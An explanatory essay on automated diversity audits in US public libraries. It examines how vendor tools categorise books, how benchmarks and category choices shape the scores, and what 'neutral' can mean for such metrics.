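# Can automated diversity metrics be neutral?

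## What is an automated diversity audit, and what could "neutral" mean?

An automated diversity audit uses software to measure how much of a collection, such as a library's books, represents chosen groups or themes. Public libraries in the United States mostly get these audits from the companies that sell them books. Libraries use the results to find gaps on their shelves, and sometimes to answer critics who think the library has a political agenda. Vendors and librarians often present the figures as neutral or objective. Whether that is right depends on what "neutral" means, and it can mean at least three things here.

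In ordinary English, a "diverse" collection is a varied one, but vendors use the word for books that represent historically marginalised identities or subjects. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues, 2025), a study of these tools in US public libraries, adopts the vendors' usage. An audit's headline score is the share of items that fall into at least one category on the vendor's list, so a library that stocked only books in those categories would score 100%, however little they varied.

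### One library's report

In October 2023 the book distributor Ingram finished an audit for a small library system in rural Oregon. The resulting slides, Baker County Library District's *iCurate inClusive*, are named after Ingram's service and cover 46,727 items. Ingram placed 7,190 of them (15%) in one or more of 11 categories and the other 39,537 under "Other Items". Eight of the categories combine a group's name with the word "Interest": Black, Asian, Latine, Indigenous, Middle Eastern, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+. The other three are "Multicultural", "Mental Health" and "Neuro and Physical Diversity", which covers disability.

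A list like this, of the groups or themes an audit sorts items into, is its category scheme. Black Interest was the largest category in Baker County, with 2,349 items, and Muslim Interest was the smallest, with 192. The 11 counts add up to 8,387, more than 7,190, because one book can belong to several categories.

A score of 15% means little alone, so Ingram printed it next to a benchmark for comparison, the 14% average for public libraries. Ingram used the same 11 categories and averages in its report for a larger library, Mead Public Library in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, titled *iCurate inClusive*.

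| Share of items in at least one category | Baker County | Mead | Public library average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Adult | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Children's | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Teen | 34% | 34% | 25% |

A benchmark does not give a library a goal. At the Oregon board's next meeting, according to Baker County Library District's *Library Board Regular Meeting Minutes* (2023), board member Kyra Rohner asked whether there was a target. The director, Perry Stokes, had not found a standard one and said that it "is up to us". He was pleased that the library came out slightly above average, planned to work on the weaker categories, and wanted to repeat the audit in about three years. The audit cost $4,200, paid for by a foundation grant, and Stokes said the library had submitted about a third of its collection.

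The choice of benchmark can change how a result looks. In Bartholomew County, Indiana, the library used collectionHQ, a rival service then owned by the distributor Baker & Taylor. According to the local newspaper, The Republic, collectionHQ put 34,580 of the library's 229,156 items, about 15%, in its 12 categories. That was a little below the averages it gave, which were 18.4% for large libraries, 15.6% for very small ones and 16.7% for the Midwest. The library was far behind on another benchmark used by its director, Jason Hatton, the make-up of the local population. *Identifying gaps* (Bouthier, 2023) reported that about 1.6% of the library's materials related to Asian populations, while Hatton put the Asian share of the county's residents at about 8%.

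### From hand counts to vendor tools

People counted representation in books long before software did. *Using Data From Collection Diversity Audits* (Gates, McGaughey and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to Nancy Larrick, who surveyed 5,206 American children's books from the early 1960s and found that 6.7% included a Black character. Library audits took shape in 2017, when the librarian Karen Jensen published a method for auditing teen collections. Librarians chose their own categories, sampled books, and looked at covers, illustrations, reviews and author biographies, sometimes reading a few pages.

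The public library in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, took three years to audit its young adult fiction. In 2018 it checked 20% of the books and found that about 16% of those had protagonists or themes outside a white, able-bodied, heterosexual norm. After the library changed its buying, the share was 25.5% in a larger sample in 2019. The last round, in 2020–2021, covered the whole collection and found 35.5%, but by then staff were working from catalogue records, so some of that final rise may come from the change of method.

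The murder of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed led many American institutions to spend money on diversity. The pandemic also closed library buildings and left some staff with time for new projects. Many of the librarians Walsh and colleagues interviewed gave this combination as a key reason for starting an audit. Vendors saw a market, and in summer 2021 Ingram launched iCurate inClusive and Baker & Taylor launched a similar analysis through collectionHQ. OverDrive, the main supplier of library ebooks, followed in 2022.

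The new tools could finish an audit in days or weeks, while a librarian could take months to audit the children's section alone. They worked mainly by matching a library's records against the vendor's lists of titles and against subject headings, the standard catalogue labels for a book's subject. Erie County Public Library in Pennsylvania began a manual audit in 2020 and switched to Ingram the next year, once it had funding.

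The usual evidence for how fast audits spread comes from the trade magazine Library Journal, which reported that 5.5% of public libraries had done one in 2019 and 46% in 2022. These figures are not directly comparable. The first covers only audits of adult books and comes from *How Diverse Are Our Books?* (2019), a survey with 357 responses, weighted to match the sizes of libraries across the country. In the same survey, 9% reported a diversity audit of any kind, and 30% did not know whether their library had audited its adult books. The second comes from *Collection Rebalance* (2022), which had 131 unweighted responses from a mailing list of librarians who specialise in building collections. These librarians are more likely than most to know about an audit, and probably more likely to work where there is money for one; large libraries in the sample were twice as likely as small ones to have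 done an audit. Audits surely became more common, but the eightfold rise probably overstates the growth. Neither figure separates software audits from manual ones.

Walsh and colleagues found a higher rate still in January 2025. Of their 99 respondents, 67 said their library had done a diversity audit, and 40 of those had used a commercial one. Ingram's was the most common, used by 24 libraries, followed by Baker & Taylor's with 18 and OverDrive's with 12. Librarians who answer a survey about diversity audits are not a representative sample of librarians, so these figures are better evidence of which tools are popular among users than of how common audits are nationally.

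Information Today reported that Baker & Taylor sold collectionHQ in 2025 to the software company Valsoft, which kept the brand going. The distributor began to close that October, according to American Libraries' *Baker & Taylor to Cease Operations* (2025).

### Counting representation elsewhere

Outside libraries, software also counts who appears in films, whom journalists quote, which applicants employers hire, and whose work university teachers put on a syllabus. For *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media*, An and Kwak (2019) ran a commercial face-analysis program over 85,957 images that 73 brands had posted on Instagram and Facebook. Their project had the same parts as a library audit. The program supplied the categories, which were male or female, and White, Asian or Black. The benchmark was the 2010 US census, rescaled to those three races.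 On Instagram, Black models made up 8.9% of appearances, compared with 14.4% of the rescaled population, and Asian models made up 16.8%, compared with 5.6%. An and Kwak scored racial diversity as the non-white share of models, so a brand that showed only Black models would get the top score. They chose this share over entropy, a measure researchers often use of how evenly items spread across categories, because the share was common in earlier studies and easy to interpret.

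### Three senses of neutral

When someone calls an audit neutral, they may be making any of three claims.

- **Consistency**: the software applies the same rule to every item, whoever runs it.
- **Value-freedom**: no moral or political judgement enters the result.
- **Even-handedness**: the result does not favour one side of a political dispute.

Computers are good at consistency, so it is easy to slide from the first meaning to the others. One book that shows the gap is *What Really Happened in Wuhan* (2021), an account of the origins of COVID-19 by the Australian journalist Sharri Markson. Walsh and colleagues found it under "Asian Interest" in one vendor's report. The book trade's subject headings for it include contagious diseases, geopolitics, conspiracy theories and, oddly, travel in China. Most vendors do not publish their exact rules, so suppose this one uses the simplest rule that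 would give this result, which counts a book under Asian Interest if any of its headings contains the word "Asia".

That rule is consistent. It would put Markson's book in the same category in Oregon and Wisconsin, today and next year, whatever the librarian thought of it.

The audit is not value-free. Somebody decided to include Asian people among the groups worth counting, to take a heading about a place as a sign that a book is about people, and to ignore how the book treats its subject. Vendors often say that they leave out inaccurate or harmful portrayals, but then a person has to judge which portrayals are harmful. Philosophers disagree about whether any classification could avoid value judgements altogether.

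The rule is not even-handed either, at least in the dispute where audits matter most, which is whether libraries need more books of this sort or already have too many. An audit that follows it can reveal a shortage only in the categories on its list, and vendors supply lists of titles to fill those gaps. Ingram's report has columns for Jewish and Muslim Interest but none for Christian, so a resident who thinks the library has too few Christian books can't use it to check. One could fairly reply that an audit meant to find neglected groups has little reason to count Christian material, because libraries already look for it more than for that of any other religion (82% of them did so in Library Journal's 2019 survey). But that reply assumes that neglect of minority groups is the problem to measure, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

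The same issue came up at the Indiana board, where one member, Laura Hack, wanted books that show underrepresented groups in a positive light and asked whether a less flattering book would still count. Hatton confirmed that it would, and said that books "pro and con" count equally in the LGBTQIA+ category. This rule seems fair in one sense, because it treats each book the same regardless of viewpoint. But neither Hack nor a parent with the opposite worry can tell from the category total which way the books lean.

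Value-freedom is also different from even-handedness. A count of a town's residents may be as free of moral judgement as a count can be and still help one side in a dispute over building a new school. A committee with members from both sides of a dispute could agree on a list of categories full of value judgements that both sides accept. So showing that an audit contains value judgements is not enough to show that it is biased towards one side.

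### The study by Walsh and colleagues

There is little academic work on the commercial library tools, so the study by Walsh and colleagues is especially important. The study appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They asked how common automated audits are and what they cost, how the tools work, and whether library workers find them nuanced, trustworthy and useful. They concluded that the tools appeal to libraries partly because of their "framing as neutral or objective", and that this framing is more valuable when libraries are under political scrutiny.

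They drew on four kinds of evidence. The first was an anonymous online survey, sent to mailing lists and online groups for public librarians. It ran from 14 to 21 January 2025 and yielded 99 usable responses from 26 states after they filtered out a burst of fraudulent entries. The second was interviews with 14 library workers. They found seven through the survey and two through other interviewees, and had spoken to the first two in July 2023. Nine of the 14 worked at libraries that had used a vendor's tool; the rest had audited in-house or not at all.

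To estimate costs, they searched GovSpend, a database of government purchases, and found 35 entries directly about diversity audits. They also looked at several years of spending by two large Midwestern libraries. They read the vendors' product descriptions, marketing material, webinars and case studies, and talked informally with vendor staff.

Walsh and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The survey respondents chose to take part, and several interviewees were found because they or their libraries had spoken publicly about audits, so the sample probably leans towards people interested in the subject. Because the survey was anonymous, more than one person may have answered from the same library. Thirty-seven respondents came from the Northeast and two from the Southwest. GovSpend's records are also incomplete.

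A more important limit for the question of neutrality is that none of the four kinds of evidence measures accuracy. Walsh and colleagues did not check how a vendor had sorted a set of books whose contents they already knew. The Wuhan book shows that strange placements happen, but not how often. Walsh and colleagues also support the audits' purpose and call the lack of diversity in library collections an urgent problem. A reader who doubts that can still use their survey counts, though perhaps not all of their recommendations.

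The survey closed the day after Donald Trump returned to office, before his administration's policies could have changed much in libraries. In March 2025 Trump ordered the dismantling of the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the federal agency that funds public libraries, and in May he fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. A federal judge reversed the dismantling in November, according to Michigan Public's *A 200-year-old book distributor is closing* (2026). The agency had helped pay for Diverse BookFinder, a free audit tool for picture books. Walsh and colleagues added some of these events to their discussion before publication, and were unsure whether libraries could keep running diversity audits, "at least under this name". But their respondents had been describing an earlier situation of state laws and local campaigns against particular books.

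## How does an audit tool turn a library catalogue into a score?

People make most of the choices behind an automated audit before a library asks for one. A publisher picks subject headings that will help sell a book, and a cataloguer may add others. The vendor decides which headings count, draws up lists of titles and sets the categories. The library chooses which records to send and, with some tools, can correct the results. The software applies these choices to tens of thousands of books at once. How much a library can check depends on the step and the vendor.

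### Finding the library's books

For an Ingram audit, the library emails a file of ISBNs for the titles it wants checked. In American Libraries' *Building Diverse Collections* (2023), Samantha Hodge of Kent District Library in Michigan recalled that a colleague put the file together in minutes. Baker & Taylor's collectionHQ works from a library's running records and refreshes its results every month. OverDrive audits only the ebooks and audiobooks it supplies to the library, so it already has the list.

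The library controls this step and can see it, within limits the vendor sets. Ingram's audit covers only English-language print books on its own stock list of more than 19 million titles, so picture books in Spanish add nothing to a library's Latine Interest count.

The software then looks up each ISBN in the vendor's database. An ISBN belongs to one edition of a book, and a reprint may have a new one. Ingram had the most recent ISBNs, so the Kent audit missed some older titles that publishers had since reprinted. It also missed some self-published books and some from independent presses. One librarian whom Walsh and colleagues interviewed got a recommendation to buy a book the library already owned in another edition. Gates and colleagues reported that Ingram could audit only 62% of the circulating print collection at Erie County Public Library.

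A librarian can find the missing books by comparing the results with the original file. Kent's staff noticed theirs while loading Ingram's categories into the library's own catalogue, where readers can now search by category. The missing books' effect on the score is harder to determine, because old, self-published and small-press titles may well differ from the rest of a collection in whom they are about, and the audit gives no information on whether they do.

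### Looking up the subject headings

Vendors take subject headings from two systems. The Library of Congress maintains LCSH, which covers topics, places, periods, genres and ethnic groups. The Book Industry Study Group, a trade body, maintains BISAC, mainly for publishers and bookshops. Publishers assign BISAC headings while producing a book. Most libraries get their Library of Congress headings in ready-made records from vendors or from OCLC, which runs the shared catalogue WorldCat. Cataloguers can edit those records, but small libraries mostly use them unchanged.

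Walsh and colleagues looked up three well-known books, using Seattle Public Library's catalogue for the first system and publishers' websites for the second. The table shows their results in shortened form.

| Book | Library of Congress headings | BISAC headings |
|---|---|---|
| *Beloved*, Toni Morrison's novel about a woman who escaped slavery | African Americans, enslaved women, slavery, infanticide, Ohio | Literary fiction, popular fiction |
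| *Fun Home*, Alison Bechdel's comic-strip memoir about her own and her father's homosexuality | Bechdel, cartoonists, graphic novels | Comics: memoir, LGBTQ+, humorous |
| *The Satanic Verses*, Salman Rushdie's novel, which draws on the life of Muhammad | Airplane crash survival, life change events, East Indians in England, London | Literary, fantasy, psychological and popular fiction |

A tool that used only BISAC headings would count *Fun Home* as an LGBTQ+ book and miss that *Beloved* has anything to do with Black Americans. A tool that used only Library of Congress headings would do the reverse. Neither set of headings for Rushdie's novel mentions Islam, so neither would lead the software to file it under a Muslim or religious category, although "East Indians" might put it under an Asian one. Using both systems clearly helps. Baker & Taylor and Ingram use both, while OverDrive uses only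 BISAC. These gaps don't show that any vendor overlooks *Beloved*, because a tool can also use a title list to find books that the headings miss.

Novels are hard to categorise because their headings may give only a genre. Carol Green of Chattanooga Public Library helped to shape the collectionHQ tool while Baker & Taylor was developing it. According to Library Journal's *DEI Audits*, she noticed that it had not properly categorised the Chinese American novelist Amy Tan. The company responded by letting librarians add titles by hand. That works for Tan, whom most librarians know, but a first novelist's book could be left out because no librarian notices the error.

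The same heading can also mean different things on different books. The library blog RA for All (2025) discussed the horror novel *Black Flame*, which has a BISAC heading for transgender subjects. The blogger thought the heading was there mostly because the author is transgender, though the book also has a transgender character. The blogger then asked what happens when the same heading is given to *Irreversible Damage*, a book hostile to the rise in teenagers identifying as transgender. A program that matches headings can't distinguish whether a heading reflects the author's identity, a character's identity or the book's argument.

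Some of the trouble is bad data. Anderson and Liu (2025), in *Adopting Critical Cataloging Practices Post Diversity Audit*, describe most cataloguers as generalists who rely on shared records for subjects they know little about. A library that wants to change an official Library of Congress heading faces a long approval process. Anderson and Liu also cite a survey in which 86% of 138 respondents named a lack of staff as an obstacle to better descriptions. Several librarians in Walsh and colleagues' study thought vendors' records had got worse since the pandemic, as staff left and costs rose. BookNet Canada, which provides data services to the Canadian book trade, tells libraries there is currently "no reliable source" of the metadata a diversity audit needs.

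Anyone can look up a book's headings in a library catalogue or on a publisher's site. But if a library sends Ingram only ISBNs, and not its own headings, any improvements its cataloguers have made probably don't reach the audit.

### The vendors' own lists

Title lists fill some gaps in the headings, and they depend more directly on someone's judgement. At Ingram, 11 librarians maintain the database, working from reviews, publishers' data and Library of Congress headings. Library Journal's *Ingram iCurate inClusive* gives Ingram's definition, which covers books about the experiences and ideas of underrepresented groups, as well as books on any subject by authors "known to identify" with one of those groups.

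Baker & Taylor set out its method in collectionHQ's *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Analysis* (2022), a tip sheet for customers. A title could qualify in any of five ways:

- the magazine Kirkus had put it on one of its diversity lists;
- a Baker & Taylor librarian had reviewed it;
- it had a BISAC heading that the company linked to one of its topics;
- it had a suitable Library of Congress heading;
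- a library had added it.

OverDrive uses lists of prize-winners, such as the Stonewall Book Awards for LGBTQ+ writing, and lists compiled by its own librarians. OverDrive's *Diversity, Equity & Inclusion Audit* (2023), made for a group of libraries in New York State, checks the collection against nearly 70 lists, with names like "Diverse Romance" and "BIPOC Crime Fiction Reading List".

A library can see which of its books counted toward its score. In collectionHQ it can also see which kind of source qualified each book, alongside the book's BISAC headings. It can't see the vendor's whole database or learn why a vendor's librarian left out a particular title. One librarian interviewed by Walsh and colleagues described the general effect as "smoke and mirrors".

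Customers of collectionHQ can remove a book from a topic, for example because it relies on stereotypes, and if enough libraries do so the book is removed for everyone. In March 2024 the company also recruited six partner libraries in the United States, Britain and New Zealand to help classify books. Its announcement (collectionHQ, 2024) quoted Baker & Taylor's chief executive, Aman Kochar, who conceded that identifying such material "can be subjective". The company said it had chosen the partners by how closely their classifications matched its own, "to ensure the accuracy" of the tool. The partners can add books that the database lacks, but their agreement with collectionHQ is not evidence that its classifications are right, because a library that disagreed would have been less likely to be chosen.

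### Sorting books into categories

The vendor also writes the categories and the rules that connect headings to them. Walsh and colleagues compared the three main tools as they stood in early 2025.

| | Baker & Taylor (collectionHQ) | Ingram (iCurate inClusive) | OverDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Both heading systems, Kirkus and staff lists, customers' additions | Both heading systems, staff lists, some manual review | BISAC headings, award lists, staff lists |
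| Categories | 12, some with subcategories | 11 | 16, built from 500 BISAC headings |
| Scope | Books from any seller, in any language | English-language print books that Ingram sells | Digital books that OverDrive sells, in any language |
| Price | Free with a subscription; otherwise about $6,000 to over $13,500 for the first year | $1,500 for one age group, $4,200 for all three | Free with a subscription |
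| Disclosure | Type of source for each title; not the full criteria | Categories for each title; not the full criteria | All 500 headings |

OverDrive, Baker & Taylor and Ingram all have categories for Black, Asian, Latino, Indigenous, LGBTQ+ and disabled people, and for mental health. Only OverDrive has categories for women, immigration, class, city life and "Alternative Family", and only Baker & Taylor has one for substance abuse. Ingram counts Jewish and Muslim books, and Baker & Taylor counts those as well as Buddhist, Hindu, agnostic and atheist ones. A history of women's suffrage would therefore count in an OverDrive audit, but not in an Ingram one unless it fitted another category. The difference comes from the companies' choices about what to count, not from a mistake by either one.

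Most of the rules linking headings to categories are private, but Baker & Taylor has published examples. One puts a book with the headings "Cooking, Middle Eastern; Arab American" into "Middle Eastern & North African". A librarian who wanted nonfiction on Indigenous and Middle Eastern subjects told Walsh and colleagues that a vendor had recommended mostly cookbooks. Rules like the cooking one are reasonable for a single book, but applying them to a whole catalogue may explain that result. Another librarian asked why a big vendor put books about basketball only under "Black interest".

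The cookbook complaint doesn't apply to every library's existing collection. In Baker County Library District's report, only 4 of the 131 adult nonfiction items under Middle Eastern Interest and 7 of the 262 under Indigenous Interest were in the Dewey 600s, which include cookery, medicine and engineering. Cookbooks may be more prominent among recommendations because Ingram, for one, ranks its suggested titles by their sales to libraries. Walsh and colleagues do not say which vendor the librarian used.

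The odd placement of *What Really Happened in Wuhan* under "Asian Interest" probably began when someone in the book trade gave the book a travel heading, and the vendor's staff may have had a chance to correct it. Of the three main vendors, only Ingram uses the label "Asian Interest", and its method includes manual review by staff. If this was Ingram's report, the reviewers either did not check the book or saw nothing wrong with its placement.

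Librarians objected more often to the breadth of the categories than to odd placements. One interviewee, who serves a Tribal Nation, complained that vendors assume a book about Cherokee experience is connected to the Mandan people of North Dakota. "The granular level is the better level," this librarian said. A survey respondent thought that grouping all "Indigenous" material was like treating "European" as a single subject. Baker County's Ingram report lists 703 items of Indigenous Interest but doesn't break them down by nation, so a librarian there can't tell from the figure whether any concern the peoples of eastern Oregon.

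The category "Black" raised the same problem, since it can cover African American, Caribbean and African writing together. One respondent said that an audit had neglected the library's "HUGE collection of African works of literature". OverDrive does separate African American from African, and the New York libraries had 957 titles in the first category and 30 in the second. Another librarian did an in-house audit to see how well the collection served a large and growing Bengali community, which the vendors' categories could not show. Baker & Taylor has since added subcategories such as South Asian, which is closer but still broader than Bengali. Ingram will discuss customised categories for an extra fee.

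In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 32 respondents (41%) said the vendors' audits were not too effective, or not at all effective, at responding to community needs. But broad categories let libraries compare themselves with others. Ingram can print an average for Indigenous Interest because every library gets the same category, and an average for Mandan books would mean little to a library in Florida. These shared categories fit none of the libraries very well, so a library that mostly wants to know whether it is serving its own town might do better with a smaller audit of its own.

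### Totals and averages

Once the software has sorted the books, someone has to decide what to count. By default, collectionHQ counts every copy, so a picture book with 20 copies counts 20 times, but a librarian can switch to counting each title once. OverDrive's category charts count titles. Its New York report gives no overall percentage, only a count for each category and the share of each list that the libraries own.

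The vendor also chooses the benchmark. Library Journal's review describes an early version of Ingram's, which compared a library with the top 5% of diverse titles that public libraries held or had bought in the past year. Ingram planned to switch to average holdings as more libraries took the audit, and its product page now describes the figure as a "public library customer average". So the 14% that Baker County saw next to its 15% is an average for Ingram's customers, and perhaps mostly for those that had bought an audit. Libraries that pay to have their diversity measured have probably worked on diversity more than most. If so, the 14% is higher than the true national average, and Baker County compares better with the country than its report suggests. The library can't check this because it sees only the average, not the libraries included in it.

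OverDrive compares a collection with the diverse titles in its own store. On most of the lists in the New York report, the libraries owned less than a quarter of the titles. Their whole digital collection came to about 7,000 titles, so these low shares don't necessarily indicate a serious shortage. No library buys everything on a vendor's list, so this benchmark will nearly always show a gap.

### The shopping list

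In the last step, the vendor that audited the collection recommends books that it sells. Ingram's spreadsheet lists prices and sales ranks and marks the titles that the library already has. Baker & Taylor and OverDrive also recommended books that they sold.

Vendors earn little from the audits themselves and more from the books that libraries buy after them. One large Midwestern library paid Ingram about $3,600 a year for audits while spending between $8.9 million and $11.7 million a year on its collection. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, respondents most often estimated that one round of auditing, including new books, cost between $5,000 and $9,000, and three put it above $30,000. Seattle Public Library bought about 1,500 new titles, nearly 4,700 copies in all, after three vendor audits in 2023.

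Half of the respondents were somewhat or very concerned about a conflict of interest. One respondent who was not concerned said that collectionHQ "does not sell books", although the book wholesaler Baker & Taylor owned it at the time.

The worry that vendors exaggerate gaps is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that they do. A vendor gains from a low score if it wants to sell books, but it may prefer a flattering one if it wants the library to renew its subscription or show the result to its board. To find out, someone would have to run the same collection through a vendor's tool and an independent one. The vendor's business does limit what it counts, though. A book that Ingram doesn't sell can't raise a library's score in an Ingram audit, however well it suits the library's readers.

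Arlington Public Schools in Virginia bought 132,207 items for its libraries from the school supplier Follett between August 2020 and May 2023, and 45% of them carried at least one of Follett's diversity tags. The district's *Library Purchases Diversity Tags (Follett)* (2023) notes that Follett set the criteria, so the company that sold the items also decided which ones counted as diverse. Its tags covered topics as varied as "African American", "Abuse" and "Canadian Regions".

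### Who owns the tools now

The survey respondent's belief that collectionHQ had no bookseller behind it became true about five months later, on 27 June 2025, when collectionHQ (2025) announced its sale to Valsoft, which also owns Edelweiss, another software business in the book trade. According to American Libraries' *Baker & Taylor to Cease Operations* (2025), collectionHQ survived when Baker & Taylor began to close that autumn, but lost its main sales and support channel in North America.

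The company was soon working with a bookseller again. In June 2026 collectionHQ (2026) announced a joint programme with Ingram and Growing Libraries. Growing Libraries supplies data on the households in a library's area, collectionHQ analyses how the collection performs, and Ingram sells the books that fill the gaps. Ingram and collectionHQ have separate owners, which is an improvement on the old arrangement, but they still work together to make the sale. A library that dislikes this has fewer other suppliers to choose from. American Libraries named only Ingram and Brodart as major suppliers of library books remaining after Baker & Taylor.

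The sale also makes collectionHQ's method harder to follow. Baker & Taylor's librarians were one of its sources, and it isn't clear who does their work now. collectionHQ's product page, *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion (DEI) Analysis*, mentions only "various industry-respected data sources". Some of the page probably predates the closure, since it still advertises a service for users of a Baker & Taylor cataloguing product.

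### Do the tools use language models?

Walsh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, the audit tools did not use artificial intelligence. That still seems true of how the tools categorize books, since none of these vendors appears to have announced that a language model now decides which books count as diverse. When LibraryIQ, a rival to collectionHQ, expanded its diversity tool in July 2026, it described more topics, deeper tagging and shopping carts filled from recommended lists (LibraryIQ, 2026). The classification still rested on BISAC and Library of Congress headings.

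Language models may also be entering audits in other ways. Follett Software, which makes library systems for schools, advertises an AI assistant that will automate cataloguing and "audit collections to align with district goals and student needs", but does not mention diversity categories. American Libraries' *2026 Library Systems Briefing* (2026) reports that OCLC has used AI to improve WorldCat records. Many libraries use those records, so a model could affect an audit by changing a heading, even if the audit tool only matches words.

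Some librarians are trying to audit their collections with language models instead of waiting for vendors. In *Batch Processing in Chat GPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a youth librarian in a library with four staff asked for help with a diversity audit of 1,026 young adult books. The librarian was using GPT-4o on a $20-a-month plan to identify the race, sexuality, disability and social class of each book's author and main characters. A language model could recognise that *Beloved* is about slavery without a subject heading for it. But it might classify the same book differently when asked twice, and the librarian would have no list of 500 headings to check the answer against.

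## How much does the score change when only the method changes?

Suppose several auditors review a library of 10,000 titles, and the collection doesn't change during the audits. Of these titles, 1,500 fit a racial or ethnic category, 500 others fit an LGBTQ+ category, and another 500 fit a mental health category. The auditors agree on which of these categories, if any, each book fits.

The three auditors still report different scores. One who counts only race and ethnicity reports 15%. Adding LGBTQ+ books raises the score to 20%, and adding mental health raises it to 25%. Nobody has made a mistake, and each auditor would get the same score again, so all three audits are neutral in the sense of being consistent. Their scores differ by up to ten points, whereas Baker County's score differed from Ingram's library average by one point.

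### Taking categories out of a real report

Ingram's headline score includes both LGBTQIA+ and mental health books. Baker County Library District's report gives no score without them, and we can only estimate a range from the category counts because a book can belong to several categories. The other nine categories have 6,839 entries between them, so at most 6,839 books would still count. If none of the LGBTQIA+ and mental health books belonged to any second category, 5,642 would remain. The score would therefore fall from 15.4% to between 12.1% and 14.6%.

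The teen collection is more sensitive. It has 1,296 counted items, with 479 entries under LGBTQIA+ and 168 under mental health. Without those two categories, its score would drop from 34% to between 17% and 28%. Ingram's teen average of 25% would drop too, by an unknown amount, so a board that removed the categories from its own score could not fairly compare it with the printed average.

### Above average or far behind

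Using a benchmark adds another choice. The table compares the invented library with two benchmarks, again using illustrative figures. In each row, the peer average uses the same categories as the library's score.

| What counts | Library's score | Average of similar libraries | Residents who belong to a counted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 15% | 12% | 30% |
| Those plus LGBTQ+ | 20% | 20% | 36% |
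| Those plus mental health | 25% | 28% | 50% |

The library scores above its peers on the narrowest list, level with them on the middle one and below them on the broadest. Compared with the population, it looks far behind on all three.

A peer average is useful for finding out whether a library is unusual. Using it as a target assumes that other libraries have roughly the right books, and if they all neglect the same group, the average won't show it. The comparison also assumes that libraries have a similar mix of sections. If two libraries matched Ingram's averages exactly, at 13% for adult and children's books and 25% for teen books, but teen books were 5% of one collection and 20% of the other, they would score 13.6% and 15.4% overall. With Baker County's mix, the same averages give about 14%, so its small lead seems to come from the books in its sections and not from the sections' sizes.

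Comparing a collection with population shares assumes that the collection should mirror its town and that a share of books is comparable to a share of people. The second assumption is questionable because some books, such as car repair manuals, are about nobody in particular. If 4,000 of the invented library's titles are like that, its 1,500 racial and ethnic titles make up 25% of the remaining 6,000, much closer to the 30% of residents. Someone would have to decide which books are about nobody, and the score would depend on that decision too.

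Matching a collection to the town's population can also give targets that few librarians would want. A town with no Native American residents would need no books about Native Americans. When Salem audited the picture books at San Diego State University in 2022, a third of the characters were Black, compared with 8% of the students and 6% of the county's public school pupils. It would be strange to conclude that the library should remove some of the books with Black characters.

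### Three ideas of diversity

These benchmarks reflect different ideas of what makes a collection diverse. The philosopher Daniel Steel and colleagues distinguished three in *Multiple Diversity Concepts and Their Ethical-Epistemic Implications* (2018), which is mainly about diversity among scientists. On the **egalitarian** concept, a collection is most diverse when every group appears equally often. On the **representative** concept, it is diverse when its groups appear in the same proportions as in some population. On the **normic** concept, it is diverse to the extent that its members depart from a norm.

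The vendors' headline score is normic, meaning that it gives the share of books that differ from some default, which the vendors seldom specify. Cedar Rapids did specify one when it counted books outside a white, able-bodied, heterosexual norm. A score that compares a library with its town is representative. A library that held only books about Black Americans would get 100% on the normic concept and the lowest possible score on the egalitarian one, while its representative score would depend on the town it served.

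Steel and colleagues argued that different concepts of diversity tend to go with different reasons for wanting it. That seems right for libraries. A librarian who wants to make up for past neglect has reason to use a normic score, while one who wants readers to encounter many kinds of lives has more reason to care about variety.

### Measuring variety

Ecologists have good measures of variety, because they need to compare forests with different mixtures of species. A common family is the Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist Mark Hill. If p_i is the share of items in group i, then

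D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The result is an effective number of groups. A collection with D = 3 is as varied as one split equally among three groups. The auditor chooses q, which sets how much rare groups matter:

- At q = 0, every group that appears at all counts the same, so D_0 is simply the number of groups.
- At q = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so one takes the limit, which is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of Shannon entropy.
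- At q = 2, D_2 is 1 divided by Σ p_i², and Σ p_i² is the chance that two items drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same group.

Suppose Library A has four groups, with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and Library B has two groups, with half its books in each. At q = 2, the squares of A's shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so A's score is 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.92.

| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
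|---|---|---|---|
| Library A, four groups | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Library B, two groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Library A, its three small groups merged | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 |

Library A is more diverse than library B at q = 0 and q = 1 but less diverse at q = 2, even though neither library has changed. The ranking depends on how much weight the auditor gives to A's small groups, and the auditor can't derive the right weight from mathematics.

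In the last row, the auditor puts A's three small groups under one label. A's D_2 falls from 1.92 to 1.72, and A no longer beats B at any of these values of q. The complaint about the "Indigenous" category is about this kind of merging. The usual score, a vendor's headline percentage, would not change, because a book counts once whether its category is "Cherokee" or "Indigenous". It therefore cannot reflect the detail that some librarians most want.

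Hill numbers require each book to belong to one group, but in a vendor's audit many books belong to several. The result also depends on how books in no category are counted. If the invented library leaves them out, its shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and D_2 is 2.27. If it treats its 7,500 other titles as a fourth group, D_2 drops to 1.69, because one group now dominates. Hill numbers also reward equal shares, which is only one of the three ideas of diversity.

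One can count opinions this way as well as groups of people. In 1995 Serebnick and Quinn used Simpson's index, a close relative of D_2, to measure how varied the opinions were in public libraries' books on subjects such as abortion and capital punishment. A library could do well on their measure and badly on a vendor's audit, or the reverse.

### Titles, copies and growing lists

According to Seattle Public Library's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2023), print books were 40% of the titles the library bought in response to its vendor audits but 79% of the copies, because it bought about six copies of each print title and usually only one of each digital title. Any audit of that library will therefore give different results depending on whether it counts titles or copies.

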